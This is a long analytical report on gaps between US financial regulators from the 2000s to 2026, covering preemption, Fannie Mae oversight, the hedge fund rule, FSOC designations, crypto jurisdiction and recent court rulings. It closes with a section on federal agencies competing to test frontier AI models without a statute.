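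The final rules of January 2004 freed national banks from most state laws on lending terms, but not from general state laws such as contract law. The rules also applied to the banks' operating subsidiaries, which were state-chartered companies. A companion rule reserved the supervision of national banks' business for the OCC and barred states from using lawsuits to regulate it indirectly.

The OCC had received about 2,700 comment letters. All the state attorneys general questioned its legal reasoning, and some members of Congress asked for a delay. The OCC issued the rules anyway, while Congress was in recess. According to GAO's *OCC Preemption Rulemaking* (2005), officials explained that a long delay would have made it harder for banks to sell their loans and left them facing many state laws. The GAO found that the OCC had generally followed the required procedure but had kept little record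 of consulting the states. The OCC had also classified the lending rule as not "significant", reasoning that it mostly restated earlier decisions, and so avoided a White House review.

John Hawke, who headed the OCC, defended the rules before the Senate in April 2004, saying that they followed court decisions and the OTS's existing approach to savings banks (Hawke 2004). The OCC also argued that unregulated lenders, not banks, were responsible for most predatory lending. Its rules included their own ban on loans that relied on the value of the house without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Wilmarth (2004), a law professor, told the same hearing that the rules would upset the balance between state and national banks and infringe the states' authority over companies they had chartered. Opponents of state AI laws now make the OCC's argument about conflicting state requirements.

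The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* (2018) discusses two Supreme Court cases that followed. In *Watters v. Wachovia* (2007), the Court held that Michigan could not license or inspect a national bank's mortgage subsidiary. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), it held that a state attorney general could sue national banks to enforce state laws that federal law had not displaced. The states thus regained the power to sue after the housing crash, but they still could not inspect the banks' books at will. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ended the protection for subsidiaries and made it harder for the OCC to preempt state consumer laws.

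### Did the state laws change lending?

Two studies used the differences between states to measure the effects of these laws. In *The Impact of Local Predatory Lending Laws on the Flow of Subprime Credit* (2006), Giang Ho and Anthony Pennington-Cross compared neighbouring counties across state borders where only one of the two states had a law. Such counties tend to have similar people and house prices, so a difference in lending is more likely to come from the law. The typical law had little effect on the number of subprime applications or loans, although stricter laws could have large effects. This is evidence against the claim that state laws generally cut off credit, but it does not show that the loans became safer.

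Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani studied the 2004 preemption in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017). They compared changes in lending between counties where national banks had large and small market shares, in states with and without laws against predatory lending, because preemption should have mattered most where a state had such a law and national banks made many of the loans. They estimated that preemption raised annual lending by 11% in 2004–2006, and associated this increase with house prices growing 3.3 percentage points faster a year. Mortgage delinquencies were lower in the boom years and higher in the bust.

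The second study suggests that the state laws had been restraining national banks, and that removing that restraint made the local boom and bust worse. But the 11% includes both sound and bad loans, and the design depends on the assumption that those counties did not differ in some other way that mattered after 2004. Preemption also cannot explain most of the subprime boom. Independent lenders did not benefit from the OCC's rules, and many lent recklessly in states that still had the power to stop them.

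### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies with federal charters. They bought mortgages from lenders, kept some, and turned the rest into securities that they guaranteed. Investors assumed the government would rescue the companies, which let them borrow cheaply. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to keep them financially sound. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress left general regulatory authority with the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD also set the companies' targets for lending to poorer households.

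Congress had set the companies' minimum capital by law, at 2.5% of the mortgages and other assets they held and 0.45% of the mortgages they only guaranteed. For $1 billion of mortgages, that meant $25 million of capital if they kept the loans and $4.5 million if they only guaranteed them. A bank generally needed $40 million to hold the same loans. OFHEO could add a requirement based on a stress test, but Congress had prescribed much of that test too. OFHEO could not put a failed company into receivership, the process used to wind up insolvent banks.

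On 4 February 2003 OFHEO published a study of what would happen if one of the companies got into serious trouble. Its director, Armando Falcon, had ordered the study more than two years earlier. OFHEO's *Systemic Risk* (2003) called the possibility of either company failing or contributing to a financial crisis "remote", but Falcon said that severe difficulties at one of them could disrupt the housing market and the financial system. The Bush administration soon raised the same concern, noting that six out of ten banks held the companies' debt worth more than half their capital, according to National Mortgage News' *Bush Firm on New GSE Regulator*.

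Yet on the day the study appeared, the White House tried to replace Falcon, the New York Times reported in 2008. The nominee was Mark Brickell, a former J.P. Morgan banker who had lobbied against regulating swaps in the 1990s. That June, Freddie Mac removed its top executives over accounting failures that OFHEO had missed. The scandal embarrassed Falcon, but it also kept him in his job. Paul Sarbanes, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted him to stay until he had finished investigating, according to *Key Dem Wants Falcon to Stay* in National Mortgage News. The Senate never confirmed Brickell, and Falcon stayed until 2005.

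OFHEO's budget also exposed it to pressure. The two companies paid its costs through fees, but unlike the bank regulators, it could spend only what Congress appropriated each year. In a 2006 report on Fannie Mae's accounting, OFHEO found that the company's executives had told lobbyists to get Congress to request an investigation of the agency by HUD's inspector general. They had also sought a provision in a spending bill to withhold money until Falcon left. OFHEO was a party to this fight, and some of the complaints against it had a basis. Its own staff had told HUD's investigators that its leaders cared more about repairing its reputation than about the companies' soundness, according to Asset Securitization Report's *OFHEO in the Hot Seat*. Congress eventually gave OFHEO its full request of $59.2 million for 2005, about twice its 2003 budget.

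Congress found it harder to give OFHEO more power. *Statement of the Honorable Armando Falcon, Jr* (Falcon, 2003) gave the Senate a list of proposed changes to the law in July 2003. In September, Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, said that the companies faced no crisis and that exaggerating their problems would reduce the amount of affordable housing. In 2005 he supported a reform bill, which the House passed 331 to 90. The Senate Banking Committee approved a stricter version on a party-line vote, but it never reached the floor. The Senate bill would have forced the companies to shrink their mortgage portfolios, while the House bill would have made them pay into a housing fund. The White House opposed the House bill as too weak. By then, most people in the debate wanted a stronger regulator, but they couldn't agree on what else to put in the bill.

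Congress acted once the companies were close to failing. On 30 July 2008 President George W. Bush signed a law that replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The new agency could set capital requirements and place the companies in receivership, and it did not depend on annual appropriations. The same law let the Treasury put money into the companies. On 6 September the agency took control of both, and the Treasury eventually provided about $190 billion.

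Higher capital requirements in 2003 would have reduced that bill. By the end of 2007 the companies owned or guaranteed mortgages worth about 75 times their capital, so losses of little more than 1% could wipe out that capital. It is less clear that OFHEO would have used stronger powers in time. In July 2008 its director, James Lockhart, was still describing both companies as adequately capitalised.

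### The hedge fund rule

The rescue of LTCM in 1998 had shown how little regulators knew about hedge funds, which face few restrictions on how they invest money from wealthy people and institutions. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, professional managers had to register with the SEC unless they had fewer than fifteen clients. The SEC had long treated each fund as one client, so a manager could run fourteen funds with hundreds of investors each without registering.

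The SEC changed this in 2004 by counting investors instead of funds. The rule applied to managers with at least $30 million (JURIST, *Federal appeals court strikes down SEC hedge fund rule*, 2006). Registered managers would have to give the SEC basic information and accept inspections. The SEC mainly cited fraud. It had brought 51 cases involving hedge fund managers in five years, with estimated losses of more than $1.1 billion.

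The commissioners split three to two, and other financial officials opposed the rule. Greenspan told senators in July 2004 that registration could not achieve the SEC's aims. He thought the funds' lenders and investors were better placed to watch them, and that regulation might drive away a useful source of trading. Treasury Secretary John Snow was sceptical too. The CFTC asked the SEC to exempt managers already registered with the CFTC as operators of commodity funds. None of them could stop the SEC from adopting the rule, and it did so.

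Phillip Goldstein, an investment manager, sued, and on 23 June 2006 a federal appeals court unanimously struck the rule down. In *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), Judge Randolph reasoned that a manager's client is the fund, because the manager owes his duty to the fund. He cannot also serve the fund's investors as clients, because their interests can conflict. If a fund is about to go bankrupt, the manager should advise it to do whatever keeps it solvent, but he would probably advise an individual investor to sell. Cleary Gottlieb's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Requiring Hedge Fund Managers to Register* (2006) quotes the court's finding that the SEC's reading of "client" came "close to violating the plain language of the statute".

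The SEC's way of counting investors was also a poor measure of risk. A manager investing $10 billion for fourteen pension funds would have stayed exempt, while one investing $30 million for fifteen individuals would have had to register. The SEC could not easily fix this because its rule relied on a threshold of fifteen that Congress had chosen for another purpose.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, announced on 7 August that he would not appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2006). A year later the SEC adopted a narrower rule against defrauding a fund's investors (*The Lesson of Goldstein v. SEC*). The rule let the SEC punish fraud but did not give it regular information about the funds. Congress supplied the missing authority in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which abolished the fifteen-client exemption. Managers of private funds with at least $150 million generally had to register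 by early 2012, and larger ones had to file confidential reports that regulators could use to look for threats to the financial system.

Later events partly supported Greenspan's doubts about registration. Bernard Madoff registered with the SEC as an adviser in 2006, and the agency did not discover his enormous fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. Hedge funds were not the main source of the 2008 losses, so the defeat in *Goldstein* probably did less damage than the delays over mortgages, even though it was the clearest legal loss for a regulator.

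### What each agency was missing

| Case | Warning | What was missing | When the power came or the agency used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgages | 2000 | Support from the agency's own leaders | July 2008 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | February 2003 | Control over capital requirements and its own budget | July 2008 |
| Hedge funds | 2004 | A statute that covered the managers | July 2010 |

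Better statutes would have helped OFHEO and the SEC, but not the Federal Reserve. Congress had told the Board to prohibit unfair practices but let it decide which ones were unfair, with no deadline. The Board's chairman did not want a rule, so nobody outside the agency had to block one. The Dodd-Frank Act dealt with the problem by moving most of this power to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose main job was protecting borrowers and other consumers.

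A general dislike of regulation does not explain the opposition either. Greenspan resisted using the mortgage power and opposed the hedge fund rule, but in the early 2000s he called for a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and limits on their size, as *Role of Federal Reserve in Bank Supervision and Regulation* records. These positions were consistent because he trusted lenders and investors to restrain a private firm when their own money was at risk, but did not expect them to restrain companies they thought the government would rescue. His mistake over mortgages was to assume lenders would be careful with loans they planned to sell within weeks.

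## 2010–2026: a council of regulators, crypto-assets and new limits from the courts

Congress expected firms to find new gaps between the regulators after 2008, so in the Dodd-Frank Act it created a standing body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, to look for them. The council has put four companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but none was still under it by the end of 2018. Crypto-assets fell into a new gap between the SEC and the CFTC, which Congress had not closed by December 2026. An agency that tried to close such a gap by reading an old statute broadly would also have faced stricter courts and a stronger White House than the CFTC faced in 1998.

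### Ten votes and one veto

The Council's ten voting members are the Treasury secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC; and an independent insurance expert. It also has five nonvoting members, mostly state officials.

The Council's strongest power is to designate a company, which must then follow standards that the Federal Reserve sets for its capital, its cash reserves and its plan for an orderly bankruptcy. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury secretary's (Council notice, Federal Register, 2026). When every seat is filled, that means seven votes. If the Council had existed in 1998, Brooksley Born would have held one of its ten votes, and Robert Rubin, as Treasury secretary, could have vetoed any designation.

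The Council can designate only companies that have at least 85% of their revenue or assets in financial activities. If the danger comes from an activity that many firms share, the Council can only recommend that existing regulators tighten their rules, and those regulators may refuse. It can therefore deal with a single company like AIG more easily than with a whole market like swaps.

### MetLife goes to court

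The Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, and only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In July 2013 the Council told MetLife, a large life insurer, that it was considering the company for designation. MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff 12 times and handed over more than 21,000 pages. On 18 December 2014 the Council's members voted nine to one to designate MetLife.

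The process had taken 17 months from the first notice. AIG went from its first large collateral demand to its rescue in 14 months, so the Council would have to start well before a company was visibly in trouble.

On 30 March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cancelled the designation. She rejected MetLife's claim that its foreign business made it ineligible, but found three faults in the Council's reasoning:

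- In its 2012 guidance the Council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach.
- It had also promised to designate a company only if its distress could do "significant damage" to the economy. It added up what others stood to lose, including $30.6 billion on one type of MetLife security, but never estimated how much they would actually lose.
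- It refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

The Council had a reasonable answer to part of the second criticism. MetLife wanted it to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the exposures. The Council replied that creditors might sell that collateral in a hurry and push down prices for everyone else, but it did not estimate the size of that effect either.

Collyer's ruling on cost is more debatable. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider cost before regulating emissions from power plants. That statute required the EPA to regulate if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". But Congress gave the Council a list of ten factors to consider, and the cost to the company is not one of them.

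Treasury Secretary Jack Lew complained that the ruling left MetLife "subject to even less oversight than before the financial crisis", American Banker reported. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, replied in The Washington Times (2016) that Collyer had found only that the Council failed to justify its decision, and had not decided whether MetLife was dangerous. Scott described the ruling correctly, but Lew was right about its effect. The government appealed, then settled in January 2018 under the Trump administration.

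MetLife has not failed or needed a rescue since a court struck down its designation. This is weak evidence that the Council overstated the danger. Even if MetLife had had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would still have had about a 90% chance of surviving ten years. The Council had never claimed that MetLife was likely to fail, only that its failure could do great damage. MetLife also spun off much of its American retail life insurance business in 2017, and state regulators continued to supervise its insurance companies. If the designation had survived, its supporters would probably have credited it for MetLife's stability over those ten years.

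The Council released the other three companies itself. General Electric sold most of GE Capital's business and got it released in June 2016, which suggests that designation can make a company shrink. AIG followed in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

### The guidance changes with the administration

Since the MetLife ruling, each administration has rewritten the guidance on designation.

| Guidance | Try to fix the activity before designating a firm? | Weigh costs against benefits? | Assess how likely the firm is to fail? | Harm that counts as a threat |
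| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | No | No | Promised, but not done for MetLife | "Significant damage" to the economy |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |
| 2023 | No | No | No | Could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The case for the 2019 approach is that singling out one firm puts it at a disadvantage to competitors in the same business, and that existing regulators usually know more about that business than the Council does. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) notes that the cost test also follows the MetLife ruling. In 2023 the Council dropped the requirement to start with activities so that it could respond to threats from any source.

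The Council voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to propose returning to its earlier approach, according to *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) by the Investment Company Institute, the investment funds' trade association, which welcomed the change. *Back to the Future* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation". The Council would also start to consider whether regulation threatens financial stability by holding back economic growth.

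The Council's staff presented the public comments on 15 July, and the members were still working on a final version of the guidance, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports votes on a budget and on minutes at the next meeting, on 29 September, but mentions no vote on the guidance.

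Guidance is easier to change than a statute, but after the MetLife ruling it can still constrain the next administration. If the Council adopts the 2026 proposal, a later Council that wanted to designate a firm without a cost test would first have to replace the guidance, as the Council did in 2023, or risk losing in court again. Addressing an activity before designating firms also works only if some agency has power over that activity. The Council acknowledged this in 2019, when it said it might still designate a firm if, for example, no regulator had authority over the activity.

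### How to make agencies cooperate

The 2026 proposal includes one new procedure, under which the Council could notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask for a written reply by a set date. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi recommended similar procedures in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. They chose the phrase "shared regulatory space" because agencies seldom have identical powers, and more often each has some of the powers needed to address a problem.

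The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up Freeman and Rossi's work in 2012. It recommended legal duties to consult, as well as the joint rules and formal agreements they favoured. Agencies already do a good deal of this, and according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, most joint policymaking is voluntary.

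Car emissions are one of Freeman and Rossi's best examples. The EPA regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the Transportation Department regulates fuel economy. Burning a gallon of petrol releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so the two agencies regulated almost the same thing. In 2010 they issued a joint rule that let a manufacturer meet both sets of standards with one fleet. Freeman knew the process from the inside as a White House adviser on energy and climate in 2009–2010, a role disclosed in their report to the Conference (Freeman and Rossi 2012).

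These tools depend on the agencies having clear authority and a president who wants them to agree. Both conditions were met for cars, but neither was met for swaps in 1998. The regulators already had a coordinating body, the President's Working Group, but Born's opponents used it to organise against her. A legal duty to reply in writing might have forced the Treasury to produce the legal analysis that Born said she never received. But a duty to consult could also have given the Treasury another way to delay her.

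### Is a token a security or a commodity?

A crypto token is an entry in a shared digital ledger that its holder can transfer to someone else. US law has no single category for tokens because they do very different things. The SEC bases its claim to authority over tokens on *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about plots in a Florida orange grove. Under that ruling, a scheme is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

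Suppose a start-up sells ten million tokens at $1 each and tells buyers that the price will rise once it has built a network for storing files. The buyers are relying on the start-up's work, so it is probably selling securities. Five years later the founders have left, thousands of unconnected computers run the network, and a customer buys one of the tokens to pay for storage. That sale is much harder to classify as a sale of securities. The token probably now counts as a commodity, since the 1974 definition covers nearly anything on which people trade futures. A digital concert ticket on the same network may be neither, because its buyer is not investing and nobody trades futures on it.

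Even a token that is clearly a commodity may have no federal regulator. The CFTC supervises trading in futures and swaps on commodities. In the spot market, where people buy the commodity itself, it can punish fraud and manipulation but generally cannot make a trading platform register or keep customers' money separate from its own. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. LedgerX, an American derivatives business that FTX owned and the CFTC supervised, stayed solvent. This suggests that supervision helped, but FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, so an American law on spot trading might not have covered it.

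The CFTC and the SEC both used enforcement to claim as much authority over crypto-assets as they could. The CFTC declared Bitcoin a commodity in a 2015 case, and in 2017 the SEC reported that tokens issued by The DAO, an investment scheme, were securities. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most tokens were securities. In 2023 the CFTC sued the exchange Binance, treating Ether, the second-largest crypto-asset, as a commodity, while the SEC sued the exchange Coinbase for trading unregistered securities. That July a federal judge ruled that the company Ripple's sales of its token, XRP, to institutions were sales of securities, but its sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not.

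### Two committees write two bills

The crypto industry wanted Congress to settle the question and preferred the CFTC as its regulator, according to *Senate Bill Gives CFTC Oversight of Crypto Market* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. In July 2025 the House passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act by 294 to 134. The bill gave the CFTC authority over spot trading in "digital commodities" and left tokens that were securities to the SEC.

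In the Senate, the Banking Committee oversees the SEC and the Agriculture Committee oversees the CFTC, an arrangement that dates from when futures were mostly on farm products. Each committee wrote its own crypto bill, and neither had a reason to propose a single regulator. National Law Review's *Senate Releases Crypto Market Structure Bills* (2026) reports that the Banking Committee's draft dealt with both agencies and was more than 100 pages longer than the Agriculture Committee's, which gave powers only to the CFTC.

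The Agriculture Committee approved its bill in January 2026, and the Banking Committee followed in May. Senate Republicans released a merged 616-page text on 22 July, according to Daniel Frances's *CLARITY Act Delay*. By then the August recess was close, and the midterm elections would follow.

The division between the committees delayed the bill, but a dispute over ethics rules stopped it. Many Democrats wanted an ethics clause barring senior officials from profiting from crypto businesses, and President Trump's family had large crypto interests. The White House would not accept a provision aimed at the president. Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* reported in May that senators broadly agreed on how to divide the market and that the votes still needed depended on the ethics clause. Banks and crypto companies were still fighting over whether customers could earn rewards on stablecoins,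 tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027*. Democrats won both chambers in November, even though crypto campaign groups had spent $170 million. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* reported that one research firm thought progress was unlikely for two years. On 1 December two House Democrats were more hopeful about a new version in 2027, according to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026).

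The CFTC therefore still had no new statutory power over spot trading in December 2026. It and the SEC had stopped fighting and were doing what they could under existing law. On 17 March they had published a joint interpretation that sorted crypto-assets into five categories and named 18 of them, including Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, as digital commodities. The CFTC was also preparing rules for "crypto asset markets" on which people could trade with borrowed money, where it already had some authority. *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* warns that courts or a later administration could reverse such rules more easily than a statute. Spot trading without borrowed money would remain mostly under state law.

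Congress did pass a narrower law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates companies that issue stablecoins. It split the work among many agencies and gave them a year to write rules. The OCC issued its main rule on 21 October 2026, three months late, and much of the other agencies' work was still at the proposal stage, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

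In 1998 the industry and the other regulators opposed the CFTC. In 2026 the industry was asking for a law that would give the CFTC more power, the SEC was cooperating with it, and most senators seemed to accept the division of the market. The bill still failed, over a clause that had little to do with how to regulate tokens.

### Old statutes after 2022

If Congress will not act, an agency can try to use its powers under existing law, as Born believed the CFTC could. Her position was strong where it relied on the 1992 power to attach conditions to exemptions, but weak where it depended on what counted as a futures contract, because the term had no definition. Two Supreme Court decisions have since weakened that second part further.

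In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court considered an EPA plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The EPA had based the plan on a clause that let it identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Court held, six to three, that an agency claiming power over a question of vast economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised that power. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress would not normally delegate such a large decision through a vague, little-used clause. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress often uses broad words because it cannot foresee every problem.

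This ruling would have greatly helped the CFTC's opponents in 1998, because the swaps market was enormous and the 1974 statute did not mention it. Born could have answered that the 1992 amendment did, but that amendment gave the CFTC a power to exempt, which was already the basis of Arthur Levitt's objection. A court could have used the doctrine against any rule that followed her questions, though not against the questions themselves, which bound nobody. The dealers' lawyers would have said so from the start.

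The second decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), came from a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. Since 1984, judges had generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what such a statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The majority relied on a 1946 law that tells courts to decide questions of law, and complained that agencies could change their reading with each new administration. Kagan, dissenting again, thought that Congress would rather leave technical gaps to experts than to judges.

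Before 2024, the CFTC could have issued a rule that certain standardised swaps were futures and asked a court to defer to it. It might still have lost, as the SEC did over hedge funds in 2006. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of a statute that doesn't define futures. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, so the CFTC would keep much of its 1992 power to set conditions. The 2024 decision would also have weakened Levitt and Rubin's position, because a judge would owe no deference to their view of the CFTC's jurisdiction.

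### The White House and the commissions

The two changes in presidential control would probably have mattered more in 1998, because they affect an agency before it has written a rule that anyone could challenge. President Trump's order of 18 February 2025 extended White House review to independent commissions. The 1993 order that governs these reviews allows them to cover notices in which an agency only asks questions. The 2025 order also forbids officials to take legal positions that contradict those of the president or the attorney general. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

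The argument for the order is that voters can hold a president responsible for regulation only if he controls it. Central review can also catch rules that conflict with one another. But Congress made these commissions independent partly so that an industry could not stop them by winning over the White House. Under such an order, Rubin would not have needed a joint statement. The White House could have held back the concept release before publication, and an opinion from the attorney general that swaps were not futures would have settled the matter inside the government.

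On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

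Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the public. He pointed out that the FTC enforces some 80 statutes. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor calling the decision "grievously wrong". She argued that it would let a president defy the laws he is supposed to carry out. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that an agency that uses no executive power may still be protected, but that would not help one that writes and enforces rules. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately and let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continued.

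In 1998 President Clinton could have replaced Born as chair if the Senate had confirmed a successor, but the Commodity Exchange Act would have let her stay on as a commissioner, voting and speaking in public until her term ended. A president can now dismiss a commissioner in her position outright, as soon as she proposes to ask the questions. He can also dismiss commissioners who ignore a warning that he takes seriously.

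## 2023–2026: federal agencies compete to test frontier AI without a statute

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both tried to oversee frontier AI without a new law. In October 2023 Biden used a 1950 law to make developers report to the government, and his Commerce Department set up an office to test models with the developers' consent. Trump ended the reporting requirement but kept the office. After a new model alarmed officials in April 2026, Commerce, the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and parts of the White House competed over who should test such models, and no statute settled which of them should.

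### A duty to report, and an office that had to ask

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Most of it told agencies to study AI or write guidance, which needed no new authority. One part placed a duty on companies and so needed a statute behind it. For that part Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War to secure military supplies. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to assess industrial capacity. Under the order, a company training a very large model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

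The duty began at 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that computers perform during training. The order counted a cluster as very large if it could do 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would take about twelve days at full speed to reach the reporting threshold. Probably no model that existed in 2023 had reached it, so the duty applied mainly to the next generation.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose main job is export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

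Regular reports would have given the government the kind of early information it lacked about swaps dealers in the 1990s. But the order did not let Commerce require a company to fix or delay a model that had failed a safety test. The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Commerce had long used a broadly worded power in the 1950 Act to survey industries, but a company could have argued that Congress meant that power to secure military supplies, not to allow continuing supervision of commercial software. A judge might have agreed after the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *West Virginia v. EPA*, but no court had to decide the question.

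The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. The institute's work included testing models for dangerous capabilities before their release (pre-deployment evaluation). It had no statute of its own and could not require developers to provide their models. In August 2024 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily agreed to give it access to new models before and after release.

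### Revocation and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration considered Biden's approach too heavy-handed and likely to stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The reporting duty ended immediately. If Commerce had finished its rule, Trump's officials would probably have had to repeal it through another round of public comment, or ask Congress to cancel it.

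The testing office survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and asked it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recalls that CAISI was expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but the office went on evaluating models. Some of this work suited the new administration well. CAISI found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which gave businesses a reason to prefer American models.

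### Mythos, the banks and a deleted web page

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The Next Web reports that it found more than 10,000 flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and web browser. A criminal or a foreign government with such a model might break into banks or hospitals before anyone fixed the flaws.

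That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss the model. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that financial institutions had warned about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of them, Fedwire, carries almost 900,000 transfers a day, averaging more than $5 million each, and the private alternatives could not handle them all. In 1998 Robert Rubin had used the financial industry's objections against the CFTC in the President's Working Group. In 2026 the banks were likely victims of the new technology rather than its sellers, and their warnings moved the Treasury towards more oversight.

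CAISI was the obvious office to test Mythos and its successors, but it was changing directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so all the largest American developers had now agreed to such testing.

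Within days CAISI removed the announcement from its website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites one unnamed source, who said staff were told to take the page down but not why. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August, cites unnamed sources who said the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an order Trump planned to sign. The White House and Commerce would not comment on the record, even on whether the testing was continuing. Gold also reports that CAISI was told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

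### Who should test the models?

The planned order had started a fight inside the administration. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Washington Post reporters Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person calling the contest a "knife fight". Nearly everything known about who wanted what comes from anonymous sources, some of whom probably belonged to one of the camps. Named people made many of the same arguments in public, so those arguments are easier to assess than the accounts of who wanted what.

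According to The Next Web, Commerce officials argued that companies would be less willing to give their models to intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see testing by spies as a weapon. CAISI also had specialists and existing agreements, and much of the industry preferred it. It could also publish its findings, so outside researchers could check its methods and businesses could avoid unsafe models.

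The case for the intelligence agencies rested on their knowledge of foreign hackers. Some officials had in mind the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can test well, for example, whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

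Civilian and intelligence testers could have shared the work. Himes also wanted a role for Commerce, Adler thought CAISI was essential, and Gold's unnamed sources said the NSA was already working with CAISI. Decisions about what to publish and what to tell a company were harder to share. A civilian tester that finds a dangerous flaw in widely used software normally wants the maker to fix it, while a spy agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it against an adversary.

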